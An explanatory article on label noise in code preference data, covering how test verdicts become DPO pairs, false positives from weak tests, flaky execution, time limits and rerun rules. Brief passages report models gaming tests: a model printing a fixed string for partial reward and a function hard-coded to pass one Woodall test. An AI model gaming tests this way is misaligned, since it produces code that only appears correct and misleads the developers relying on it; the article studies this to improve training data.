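# Label noise in code preference data: weak tests, false positives and flaky execution

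## How test results become preference pairs

Code preference data consists of pairs of programs that attempt the same task, with a label marking one program in each pair as better. Developers use these pairs late in the training of a code model (a large language model that writes programs), once the model can already produce plausible code. They use them to teach the model which of its own attempts to favour.

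A person usually decides which of two chat answers is better, but code can be labeled more cheaply by running it. A developer runs two programs against a set of tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output, and labels the program that passes as the better one. Nobody has to read the code, so one project can label tens of thousands of programs. But the tests cover only a few inputs, and the machines running them sometimes stall, so some labels are wrong. Researchers call these errors label noise.

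### From one prompt to one pair

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python tasks. Crowdworkers wrote a description, a solution and three tests for each task. Task 11 asks for a function to "remove first and last occurrence of a given character from the string". Its tests check that removing "l" from "hello" gives "heo", removing "a" from "abcda" gives "bcd", and removing "P" from "PHP" gives "H".

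A pipeline starts by sampling: the model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Suppose it writes these three functions (named here for what they do):

```python
def delete_first(s, c):
    return s.replace(c, "", 1)

def delete_ends(s, c):
    s = s.replace(c, "", 1)
    i = s.rfind(c)
    return s if i < 0 else s[:i] + s[i+1:]

def delete_all(s, c):
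    return s.replace(c, "")
```

Next the pipeline runs the tests. `delete_first` returns "helo" where the first test expects "heo", so it fails. The other two functions pass all three tests. This pass or fail result is the program's execution label. To make a pair, the pipeline takes one program that passed as the chosen program and one that failed as the rejected program. Choosing `delete_ends` over `delete_first` makes a sound pair because `delete_ends` actually solves the task and `delete_first` does not.

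Published pipelines follow these steps closely and differ mainly in how many programs they sample and which they keep. *Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) sampled 100 programs for each MBPP problem and kept only problems with at least two passing programs and one failing one. That left 183 of 384 training problems for StarCoder-1B and 261 for the larger CodeLlama-13B. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) sampled 20 programs for most tasks and randomly paired programs that passed every test, as chosen, with programs that failed at least one, as rejected. It first discarded programs that had syntax errors or would not run, so the rejected programs run but give a wrong answer.

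The recipe is still in use. For *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled eight attempts per task from the model they were about to train, using problems from two public collections, TACO and APPS. They kept at most one passing and one failing attempt per task as a preference pair, so a task gave no pair if every attempt passed or every attempt failed. *SkelDPO* (2026), a method for training models to write faster code, also starts by running every candidate 50 times on the task's unit tests to record its outcome and running time.

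These labels are coarse. As Nechnech and colleagues point out, a program that fails only on a narrow edge case gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. This limitation is separate from noise, because the label is still correct.

### What DPO does with a pair

Most of these pipelines train with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

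$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen program and $y_l$ the rejected one (w and l stand for winning and losing). $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes program $y$ in answer to $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before DPO began. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and Nechnech and colleagues set it to 0.1.

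The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability the model now gives program $y$ divided by the probability it gave $y$ at the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues define the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of this ratio. The loss is small when the chosen program has a much higher implicit reward than the rejected one.

The formula comes from a model of human judgement, the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden quality score $r$ and a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. Rafailov and colleagues began with the language model that would earn the highest average score, less a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference. That optimal model gives each answer the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score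 gives

$$
r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).
$$

$Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The difference is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. DPO therefore fits the language model directly to the labels, with no separate model of quality. Bradley–Terry lets the worse answer win by chance, which is a reasonable way to model a human rater on a close call but a poor way to model a test suite that accepts the same bug every time.

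The gradient shows what training does to the two programs. For a single pair, the update moves the parameters in the direction

$$
\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].
$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen program and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front scales this update, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks against the label. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. It falls to about 0.27 if the model favours the chosen program by an implicit-reward gap of 1, and rises to about 0.73 if it favours the rejected program by the same gap.

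The loss gives a pair more weight when the model's ranking disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the labels are correct, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. But the loss only registers which program is labeled as chosen, not whether it passed the tests or is correct. If a wrong program is chosen over a right one, the loss pushes the model toward the wrong program most strongly when the model had ranked the two correctly. Noise-robust variants of the loss try to limit this damage.

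### How a wrong program passes and a right one fails

`delete_all` is wrong but passes the tests because the character appears exactly twice in each of the three test strings, so deleting the first and last occurrences deletes them all. The two functions give different results when the character appears three times. For "a" in "banana", `delete_ends` correctly returns "bnan", while `delete_all` returns "bnn". A wrong program that passes the tests is a false positive.

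This example comes from Austin and colleagues, who found that every solution their best model sampled for Task 11 deleted all occurrences and still passed. They then wrote harder tests for 50 tasks, including one for Task 11 that removes "l" from "hellolloll". The model solved 33 of the 50 tasks on the original tests and 29 on the harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes disappeared. That is only four tasks, and it isn't the share of programs that were wrong, because a task still counted as solved if any one of its samples passed the harder tests, even if other samples that had passed the original tests were wrong.

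A cruder false positive occurred in a task about Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63. Only one of the three tests used a real Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function that returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues saw this kind of hard-coding very rarely. Ordinary bugs on untested inputs are a more persistent worry. Nechnech and colleagues describe one in an APPS scheduling problem that asks for the minimum number of time slots for a list of tasks. The program passed the dataset's tests even though it had a bug in one of its functions. The function should have taken the larger of two values but ignored one of them, the number of tasks, so its answer was too low whenever that number was larger.

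The opposite error is a false negative, in which a correct program fails because of the tests or the machine running them. Test runners need a time limit, because some programs never finish, and they count a timeout as a failure. EvalPlus, a widely used toolkit for testing generated code, sets the limit at one second or four times the running time of a known solution, whichever is longer. If the known solution takes half a second, the limit is two seconds, and a correct program that normally takes 0.8 seconds will fail if the machine slows down by a factor of three. `delete_ends` needs only microseconds, so only a long stall would push it past one second. Stalls do happen on crowded machines, and the EvalPlus documentation warns against running 64 tests in parallel on four processor cores.

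Machine load can distort timings a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also training their model and ranked each program's speed against a fixed list of human solutions. The rankings moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points. Any verdict that depends on a time limit is subject to some of this instability, though the figure does not give the share of pass or fail verdicts that would flip.

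A pipeline's rules can also create false negatives. Gee and colleagues wanted to train for speed as well as correctness, so they ran each program 50 times and repeated the batch, up to 1,000 times, until the timings were stable. A program whose timings never stabilized was marked as failed, even if its output was correct. They expected this to be rare.

Sometimes a correct program fails because the test itself is wrong, which a faster machine can't fix. EvalPlus cut its extended version of MBPP from 399 tasks to 378 because some of the original tests were wrong.

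### Where the tests come from

How much an execution label can be trusted depends a good deal on who wrote the tests. Gee and colleagues used the tests that come with MBPP. Each problem has three tests and a human-written solution that passes them all, but three tests are few, as Task 11 shows.

Most programming prompts come without tests. Zhang, Diao and colleagues had GPT-4, a stronger model than the ones they were training, write a reference solution and a set of tests for each prompt, and they kept the tests only if the solution passed them. Between 42% and 64% of the sets passed this check, depending on the source of the prompts, and each prompt had three to five tests on average. The check removes tests that contradict the solution, but it can't detect when GPT-4 misread the task in the same way while writing both.

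*CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does not use a trusted solution. One model writes 15 programs for each task, along with tests, and a ranking method scores the programs and tests by how well they agree with each other. The higher-scoring program in each pair becomes the chosen one, and pairs with scores too similar are dropped. This produced 93,000 correctness pairs. *CodeDPO* also adds a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to reproduce the chosen program, so if that program is wrong, the model learns to copy it as well as to prefer it.

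These labels are useful despite their flaws. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained CodeQwen-1.5-Chat, which was already fine-tuned, on DPO pairs built from their GPT-4 tests. Its average pass rate on four standard benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 79.6%.

### Reinforcement learning from the same tests

Much of the later evidence about wrong test verdicts comes from reinforcement learning, which *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a standard way to improve code models after their initial training. The model writes programs during training, and each usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known use of such rewards on programming-contest problems. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of programs for the same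 task and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely.

If 4 programs in a group of 16 pass, each of the 4 gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other 12 gets about −0.58. Training reinforces a false positive among the 4 as strongly as a correct program. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such a task would also yield no DPO pair.

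Reinforcement learning generates and tests new programs throughout training. DPO can work in a similar way, and Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried a version that updates the model, samples from it again and reruns the tests. But DPO datasets are usually offline, meaning that the developer samples the programs, labels them once and stores the pairs before training starts. Gee and colleagues drew a new pair for each problem at the start of each of their 30 passes through the data, which improved results over fixed pairs. They still relied on the stored labels, so a correct program wrongly marked as failed stayed on the rejected side in every pair that included it.

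## How errors on single programs turn into wrong pairs

A pipeline builds each pair from one program that passed the tests and one that failed, so the quality of the pairs depends on how many programs the tests misclassified. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 programs are right, that the tests accept 15% of the 700 wrong ones, and that 5% of the right ones fail because a test is faulty or the machine stalls. Then 285 right and 105 wrong programs pass, while 15 right and 595 wrong programs fail. A chosen program picked at random from the 390 that passed is wrong 27% of the time, while a rejected program picked at random from the 610 that failed is right only 2.5% of the time.

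The same count works for any rates. Let $c$ be the share of the model's programs that are right, $a$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong programs that pass) and $b$ the false-negative rate (the share of right programs that fail). The chosen program is wrong with probability $w$, and the rejected program is right with probability $r$:

$$
w=\frac{(1-c)\,a}{c(1-b)+(1-c)\,a},\qquad r=\frac{c\,b}{c\,b+(1-c)(1-a)}.
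$$

These formulas assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic checkers used for reinforcement learning, starts from the same assumption. If the pipeline also picks the two programs independently, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of each of the four kinds of pair. The rates in the last two columns are illustrative assumptions.

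| Kind of pair | Chosen | Rejected | Probability | Hard tasks, steady machine (c = 0.3, a = 0.15, b = 0.05) | Easy tasks, unstable machine (c = 0.8, a = 0.15, b = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | right | wrong | (1−w)(1−r) | 71.3% | 49.2% |
| Both wrong | wrong | wrong | w(1−r) | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Both right | right | right | (1−w)r | 1.8% | 46.3% |
| Inverted | wrong | right | wr | 0.7% | 2.2% |

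Inverted pairs are rare in both columns because they require a wrong program to pass and a right one to fail. Most of the faulty pairs are tied, meaning both programs are right or both are wrong, so correctness gives no reason to prefer either. On the hard tasks, a quarter of the pairs contain two wrong programs because weak tests let some wrong programs pass. On the easy tasks, few programs are wrong, so right programs that time out on the unstable machine make up 160 of every 330 failures, and nearly half the pairs contain two right programs.

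The probability of a sound pair divided by that of an inverted one is $(1-a)(1-b)/(ab)$, which does not depend on $c$, the share of right programs. Sound pairs outnumber inverted ones by about 108 to 1 in the hard-task column and 23 to 1 in the other, and they remain more common as long as $a+b<1$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same boundary for reinforcement learning. While $1-a-b$ is positive, noise mainly slows learning, and below zero it trains the model in the wrong direction. The paper's experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary.

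This is a low bar for a preference dataset. Tests that accept half of the wrong programs and reject 40% of the right ones would meet it, yet with $c=0.3$ only a quarter of the pairs would be sound, and about half would contain two wrong programs.

Difficulty matters a great deal for tied pairs. The ratio of both-wrong to both-right pairs is

$$
\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^{2}\frac{a(1-a)}{b(1-b)},
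$$

so the odds of a wrong program enter squared. With $a=0.15$ and $b=0.05$, raising $c$ from 0.3 to 0.8 moves the ratio from about 15 to 1 down to 1 to 6. A developer with mostly hard tasks should therefore worry first about the tests, and one with mostly easy tasks about the machine.

### The false-positive rate and the wrong share

The false-positive rate is 15% in both columns of the table, but the share of passing programs that are wrong is 27% in one and 4.5% in the other. The false-positive rate is calculated over all wrong programs, and the wrong share over all passing programs. Only the wrong share measures how many chosen programs are wrong.

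Published work sometimes uses one name for both. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes. They reran programs that had passed the original tests of MBPP and of HumanEval (164 Python tasks) on the larger EvalPlus suites. Weaker models had more "false positives", meaning a larger share of their passing programs was wrong.

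Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, computed the false-positive rate itself from the programs and verdicts released with that work. It rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval's original tests. Iyengar calls this a replication, although the two quantities move in opposite directions.

Both findings can be true. Assume the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and every correct program passes. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's, even though the strong model's wrong programs pass twenty times as often. Those wrong programs may pass more often because most of them are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. A test suite's false-positive rate therefore depends on the model that writes the programs, and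 Iyengar advises measuring it again whenever that model changes.

### Hard tasks fill up with false positives

The share of passing programs that are wrong can differ as much between tasks as between models. Stroebl and colleagues described the performance of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval using two groups of tasks: easy ones, where 87% of its programs were correct, and hard ones, where 13% were. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 3.6% of passing programs are wrong on the easy tasks and 63% on the hard ones. Every failing program in this example is wrong, so 63% of the pairs from hard tasks would contain two wrong programs.

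In the extreme case, the model never solves the task at all. If each wrong program has a 15% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of sixteen samples passes is

$$
1-0.85^{16}\approx 0.93.
$$

The task then looks usable, because it has a passing program and almost certainly a failing one. With perfect tests, nothing would pass and the pipeline would drop the task. The probability of wrongly keeping it rises with the number of samples, from 48% with four to 93% with sixteen and practically 100% with the 100 that Gee and colleagues drew. Their rule of keeping only problems with at least two passing programs lowers the probability at sixteen samples only to 72%.

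Taking one pair per task strengthens the effect. A model that never solves half of the tasks and is right 60% of the time on the other half is right 30% of the time overall, as in the hard-task column. With $a=0.15$ and $b=0.05$ again, pooling all the passing programs would leave 27% of them wrong, as before. If the pipeline instead draws sixteen samples per task and takes one pair from every task that yields one, 53% of the chosen programs are wrong. The share rises because an unsolved task adds few passing programs to the pool, but a pair from it counts as much as a pair from any other task.

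A pipeline that keeps sampling until a program passes has the same problem. With the HumanEval values above, a program that passes on the first attempt is wrong about 16% of the time. One that passes on the second attempt is wrong 42% of the time, and on the third, 58%. The error rate rises because the easy tasks have dropped out by then, leaving mostly hard ones.

### When errors cluster by task

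The calculations so far assume the same false-positive rate for every task. But all the programs for a task face the same tests, so a gap in those tests can let many wrong programs pass. Stroebl and colleagues found that the difference between models came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for 140 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, and compared the public tests' verdicts with those of the full suites. The false-positive rate was zero for most problems but high for a few.

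Clustering changes how many pairs are wrong and which tasks they come from. Suppose four-fifths of the tasks have perfect tests and the remaining fifth have tests that accept 75% of wrong programs. The average is still 15%. With $c=0.3$ and $b=0.05$ on every task, and one pair per task, about 13% of chosen programs are wrong, compared with 27% when every task has the average rate. All of the wrong ones come from the weak fifth, where 65% of chosen programs are wrong. If the model also never solves the tasks in that fifth, every chosen program there is wrong and the total rises to 20%. Calculating from the average rate can therefore overstate the damage to a dataset, and it doesn't show which tasks need repair.

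Many pipelines take several pairs from each task, so a single fault can produce several wrong pairs. *ACECODER* (2025), which trained code models on automatically written tests, sampled 16 programs per question and built about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions, an average of more than six per question. The other 63% of questions gave no pair that met its criteria. One weak test suite can put a wrong program on the chosen side of every pair from its question. Checking one pair from each of 100 questions is therefore more informative than checking 100 random pairs, some of which may share a question and its errors.

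False negatives can cluster too. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The main cause was a comparison function that raised an exception on very large numbers. If a fault like this rejects every correct program, the task produces a pair only when a wrong program passes, so the chosen program is always wrong.

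The programs may also resemble one another, as the samples for Task 11 did. If all sixteen samples are near copies, they pass or fail together. The chance that at least one passes then drops from 93% toward 15%, and when they do pass, there is no failing program to pair them with. Iyengar's formulas also leave out this kind of duplication.

Clustering may also affect how much a model learns from noisy labels. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) concluded from reinforcement-learning experiments that the overall error rate alone does not describe the training signal. However, they redrew the errors each time, so their experiments did not reproduce a test suite's fixed blind spots.

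### What tied pairs teach

A pair of wrong programs could still help if the chosen one is nearer to being right, because DPO learns from the difference between the two. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by counting the bold headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average before training. After DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, it wrote 81.1, even though both answers had fewer headings than it usually wrote. Pairs with three headings in both answers left the average at 6.1, and reversed pairs cut it to 1.1. In larger experiments, they found that the chosen answer mustn't be much worse than what the model already writes. Pairs sampled from the model itself will usually meet that condition.

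Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of wrong answers in which the less wrong one was preferred. One of their four tasks was to find the shortest route through a network, where a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11 if the best is 5. Training on these pairs raised the share of correct answers by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the tasks. Pairs of a right and a wrong answer did better, gaining an average of 13.4 points in their best setting on three of the tasks. None of the tasks involved writing code, and the shortest-route task has a natural scale of wrongness that most programs lack.

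Passing the tests is a poor substitute for such a scale. In a pair for Task 11, `delete_all` could be the chosen program and `delete_first` the rejected one. Both are wrong, though `delete_all` gives the correct output on more inputs. `delete_first` is easier to repair because it contains the first step of the correct solution and only needs a second step to remove the last occurrence, while the method in `delete_all` has to be replaced. DPO would still favour `delete_all`.

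Li and colleagues saw this problem in reinforcement learning when they rewarded programs for the share of tests passed instead of requiring them to pass every test. The partial rewards favoured some shortcuts and penalized programs that needed only a small fix. They also gave the model more feedback, since 47% of the programs in groups with differing rewards scored strictly between 0 and 1, but the final models were no better overall. Qwen3-4B solved 44.2% of test problems on a single attempt when trained with partial rewards and 46.4% with all-or-nothing rewards.

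An experiment with preference pairs supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained two versions of a model that scores programs without running them, one on pairs whose preferred program passed every test and the other on pairs whose preferred program passed more than 70% of the tests. Training a code model with the strict version's scores gave a slightly better average result than training with the looser version's, 38.56 against 37.94. The looser version did better on two of the four benchmarks and lost mainly on MBPP, so this is weak evidence against using partly correct programs as the preferred ones.

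A crude measure of progress can make a model worse. *Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to write less common programming languages, gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced wrong output. The model learned to get this reward by writing programs that ignored the task and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward. Training with DPO on a hard-coded false positive, like the Woodall function that recognized only 383, could teach a similar habit.

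When both programs in a pair are correct, DPO can't learn anything about correctness from them, but its loss still lowers the probability of the rejected program relative to the other. If the rejected program failed because it is slow, the pair at least teaches the model to write faster code, but if it failed because the machine was briefly busy, the preference is arbitrary. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse and kept the model closer to its reference model. Versions of the loss that explicitly treated these pairs as ties avoided the drop in quality, but to use them developers must already know which pairs are tied, and they can't tell that from execution labels alone.

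## Flaky tests, timeouts and sandbox failures

One way to check an execution label is to rerun the program on the same tests. If the verdict changes, something other than the program and its tests determined at least one of the results. Software engineers call a test flaky when it both passes and fails on unchanged code.

Unstable execution tends to raise the false-negative rate, $b$, more than the false-positive rate, $a$, because a program has to pass every test. One spurious failure puts a correct program on the rejected side, while an incorrect program is accepted by accident only if every test that could catch it misses it on the same run. A few causes can raise either rate.

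### Why the same program gets different verdicts

The simplest cause of flaky failures is a busy machine. One test in cvbase, a Python library, starts a timer, sleeps for a second and requires the measured time to be within 10 milliseconds of one second. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026) ran this test 100 times without added load, and it passed every time. When they loaded the processor and memory with other work, it failed 6 times in 100. Load delays programs, so correct programs fail timing tests more often as load increases.

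Load also changes the order in which parallel parts of a program run. A test for selenium-wire, a tool that records web traffic, sends two requests and checks that the tool has recorded both. The recording happens in the background, and on a busy machine the check often comes too early. Leal and colleagues saw the test fail in 51 of 100 runs under load and in none without load. Scheduling can also make a wrong program pass its tests. If the program's result depends on which of two threads finishes first, the right one may finish first every time on a quiet machine.

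Network failures cause errors that are almost all rejections of correct programs, because a test that downloads a package fails when the download does. Turning the network off makes results more consistent, but it can also make a wrong result repeat on every run. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran patches (edits to an existing project) that a benchmark had accepted. For some tasks they supplied only the packages that the reference solution needs. Six of 15 accepted patches then failed every run, and all six passed once their own packages were available. They chose these tasks because the reference solution changes a package version, so the rate elsewhere should be much lower. In their main sample, none of the 59 accepted patches written in Go failed when the network was off.

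Dates and time zones can cause similar problems. A test that converts a local time without naming the zone can pass in one data center and fail in another, usually causing a correct program to be marked wrong. Rerunning the test in the same data center won't reveal this.

Test order matters when one test leaves something behind, such as a file or a changed setting, that affects the next. In the survey of 22,352 Python packages that supplied the tests for the Shaker experiments, Gruber and colleagues attributed 59% of the flaky tests they found to order. Leftovers usually make a correct program fail, but they can also make an incorrect program pass by supplying something it failed to set up. Programs can interfere with each other in the same way. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests for it. To save time during evaluation, it runs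 several candidate programs one after another in a single process, so a program that changes a global setting can alter the next program's verdict.

Tests that depend on the order of a Python set can label wrong code as correct or correct code as wrong. The order of a set of strings depends on their hashes, which Python randomizes by default each time it starts. Suppose a task asks for the distinct words of a sentence in order of first appearance, and a program returns `list(set(words))`. The program is wrong, but it passes a test with two distinct words about half the time. If the task allows any order but the test accepts only one, the same program is correct and fails about half the time.

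Unseeded randomness, meaning random numbers that differ on every run, also causes errors in both directions. One test in the Shaker experiments requires an optimizer to find the lowest point of a difficult function from random starting points. It failed 5 times in 100 on a quiet machine and 11 times in 100 under load, a difference small enough to be chance. These failures reject correct code. When the test inputs themselves are random, code with a rare bug passes whenever the inputs don't trigger it, which produces a false positive.

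### How common flaky tests are in training data

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for flaky tests in SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, two collections of tasks in which a model repairs a real software project and tests check the repair. They ran each task's reference solution three times in separate sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and kept the task only if every test gave the same result each time. This filter discarded 6.8% of the SWE-Gym candidates (166 tasks) and 9.4% of the SWE-rebench candidates. Most of the 166 had tests that depended on set order, hash randomization or time-zone conversion.

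These are percentages of tasks, not of wrong labels. Some of the discarded tasks might be stable in a pipeline that always runs the tests in the same order. But three runs miss most tests that fail only rarely. The filter also runs only the reference solution, so it can't detect an unpredictable candidate program, like the one that returns `list(set(words))`.

Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 archived evaluations of coding agents six times each, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six runs disagreed with the archived verdict, and seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. In another comparison, rebuilding the container images, which package each task's operating system and libraries, changed the majority verdict in 16 cases (0.83%). None of this changed which agent came out best. A single wrong verdict matters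 more in preference data, though, because each pair depends on only two verdicts, while a ranking averages over many tasks.

In their other experiment, Ding and colleagues reran 112 patches that the benchmark had officially rejected. Nine passed every run, and one more passed once and failed every other time. This is more worrying for the rejected side of a dataset, because a pipeline that trusted the official verdicts would have stored all nine as failures. The researchers did not establish why the nine passed.

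Many preference datasets use tests written by a language model, and these can be flaky too. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both from 2024, to extend more than 5,000 test files from four database systems, then ran the new tests 30 times. In SAP HANA, a commercial database, about 0.3% of the new tests that passed were flaky, compared with 0.07% of the existing ones. In MySQL, GPT-4o's tests were flaky less often than the existing ones, and Mistral's were flaky slightly more often.

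Even at a rate of 0.3%, flaky tests would appear in 26% of suites with 100 tests if they were spread evenly. In practice they cluster. Of the 115 flaky tests that the two models wrote, 72 depended on rows being in a fixed order when the query did not guarantee one, and all 72 were for the database DuckDB.

The models also copied flakiness from their prompts. When Berndt and colleagues gave them example tests containing a check that fails half the time, the check appeared in about two-thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. Developers should therefore rerun example tests before putting them in a prompt.

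Reading tests is not a good substitute for running them to detect flakiness. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, rebuilt two published detectors that predict flakiness from a test's source code. On unfamiliar projects, the detectors did no better than always giving the same answer. They did find nearly all the flaky tests in a benchmark limited to kinds of flakiness that are usually visible in the code. But among 86 flaky tests of whole applications, the code and log together revealed a cause for only 42%.

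### How many reruns are enough

If a test fails with probability $q$ on each run, independently of the other runs, the probability that $n$ runs include both a pass and a failure is

$$
1-q^n-(1-q)^n.
$$

Three runs are good at exposing a test that behaves like a coin flip and poor at exposing one that fails occasionally.

| Runs | Fails 50% of the time | Fails 10% | Fails 1% | Fails 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
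| 3 | 75% | 27% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 170 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% | 16% |

The last row uses an estimate by Gruber and colleagues that about 170 runs give 95% confidence that a passing test is not flaky. By the formula, 170 runs have a 95% chance of exposing a test that fails 1.8% of the time. No practical number of runs will expose every flaky test. Gültekin and colleagues describe an earlier project that ran whole test suites 10,000 times and still missed some. They also report that SAP uses 500 hours of computing a day on pre-merge reruns to handle flaky failures in a single product's tests.

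The formula assumes that $q$ is the same on every machine, but it often varies. Leal and colleagues took 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had confirmed as flaky and ran each up to 100 times normally and up to 100 times under added load. Only 62 both passed and failed on the new hardware. Of the other 75, 61 passed every run. Part of the gap may come from running each test alone, without the rest of its suite. Even so, a clean result on a quiet workstation is weak evidence that a test will be reliable on a crowded cluster, so developers should rerun tests on the machines that will produce the labels, at their usual load.

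Adding artificial load did not help much overall. Shaker, which adds this load, exposed 51 of the 137 tests, and plain reruns exposed 49. Shaker did find the cvbase and selenium-wire tests, which plain reruns missed, so it may be worth using for code that depends on timing or threads.

Rare failures matter more as suites get longer. Suppose a suite has 105 tests, close to the average of 110 that Chambon and colleagues generated per problem when they strengthened a collection of contest tasks. If each test fails spuriously 0.1% of the time, a right program fails the suite with probability

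$$
1-0.999^{105}\approx 10\%.
$$

For an MBPP task, which has three tests, the figure would be 0.3%. This assumes that tests fail independently. If one stall makes several tests fail at once, fewer programs are affected.

A false-negative rate of 10% mislabels many correct programs on easy tasks. If 80% of the programs are correct and the long test suite catches every wrong one, 29% of the failing programs are still correct. Adding tests to catch wrong programs can therefore put many correct ones on the rejected side unless execution also becomes more reliable.

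Software companies often rerun a failed test and accept a later pass so that flaky failures don't hold up work. This is risky for labels because it gives a wrong program extra chances to pass. The table compares four rules for combining the verdicts from repeated runs, using a correct program that fails spuriously on 10% of runs and the `list(set(words))` program, which is wrong but passes half of its runs.

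| Rule | Right program stored as a failure | Right program dropped | Wrong program stored as a pass | Wrong program dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Up to three runs, any pass counts | 0.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% | 12.5% | 75% |

Requiring agreement discards some data, but a pipeline that samples many programs per task usually has enough left. The requirement does not filter out a wrong program that passes because no test includes an input that would break it.

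### Setting the time limit

With a tight time limit, changes in machine load can change the labels. In their experiments on partial rewards, Li and colleagues set the limit at three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. They allowed 10 seconds for problems without a reference solution.

The minimum provides most of the protection against slowdowns for short programs. In the earlier EvalPlus example, a threefold slowdown was enough to fail a correct program that normally takes 0.8 seconds. With a 10-second minimum, the machine would have to slow down more than twelvefold. However, every program stuck in an endless loop then occupies a processor core for at least 10 seconds. With a 30-second maximum, a reference solution that takes longer would fail its own tests.

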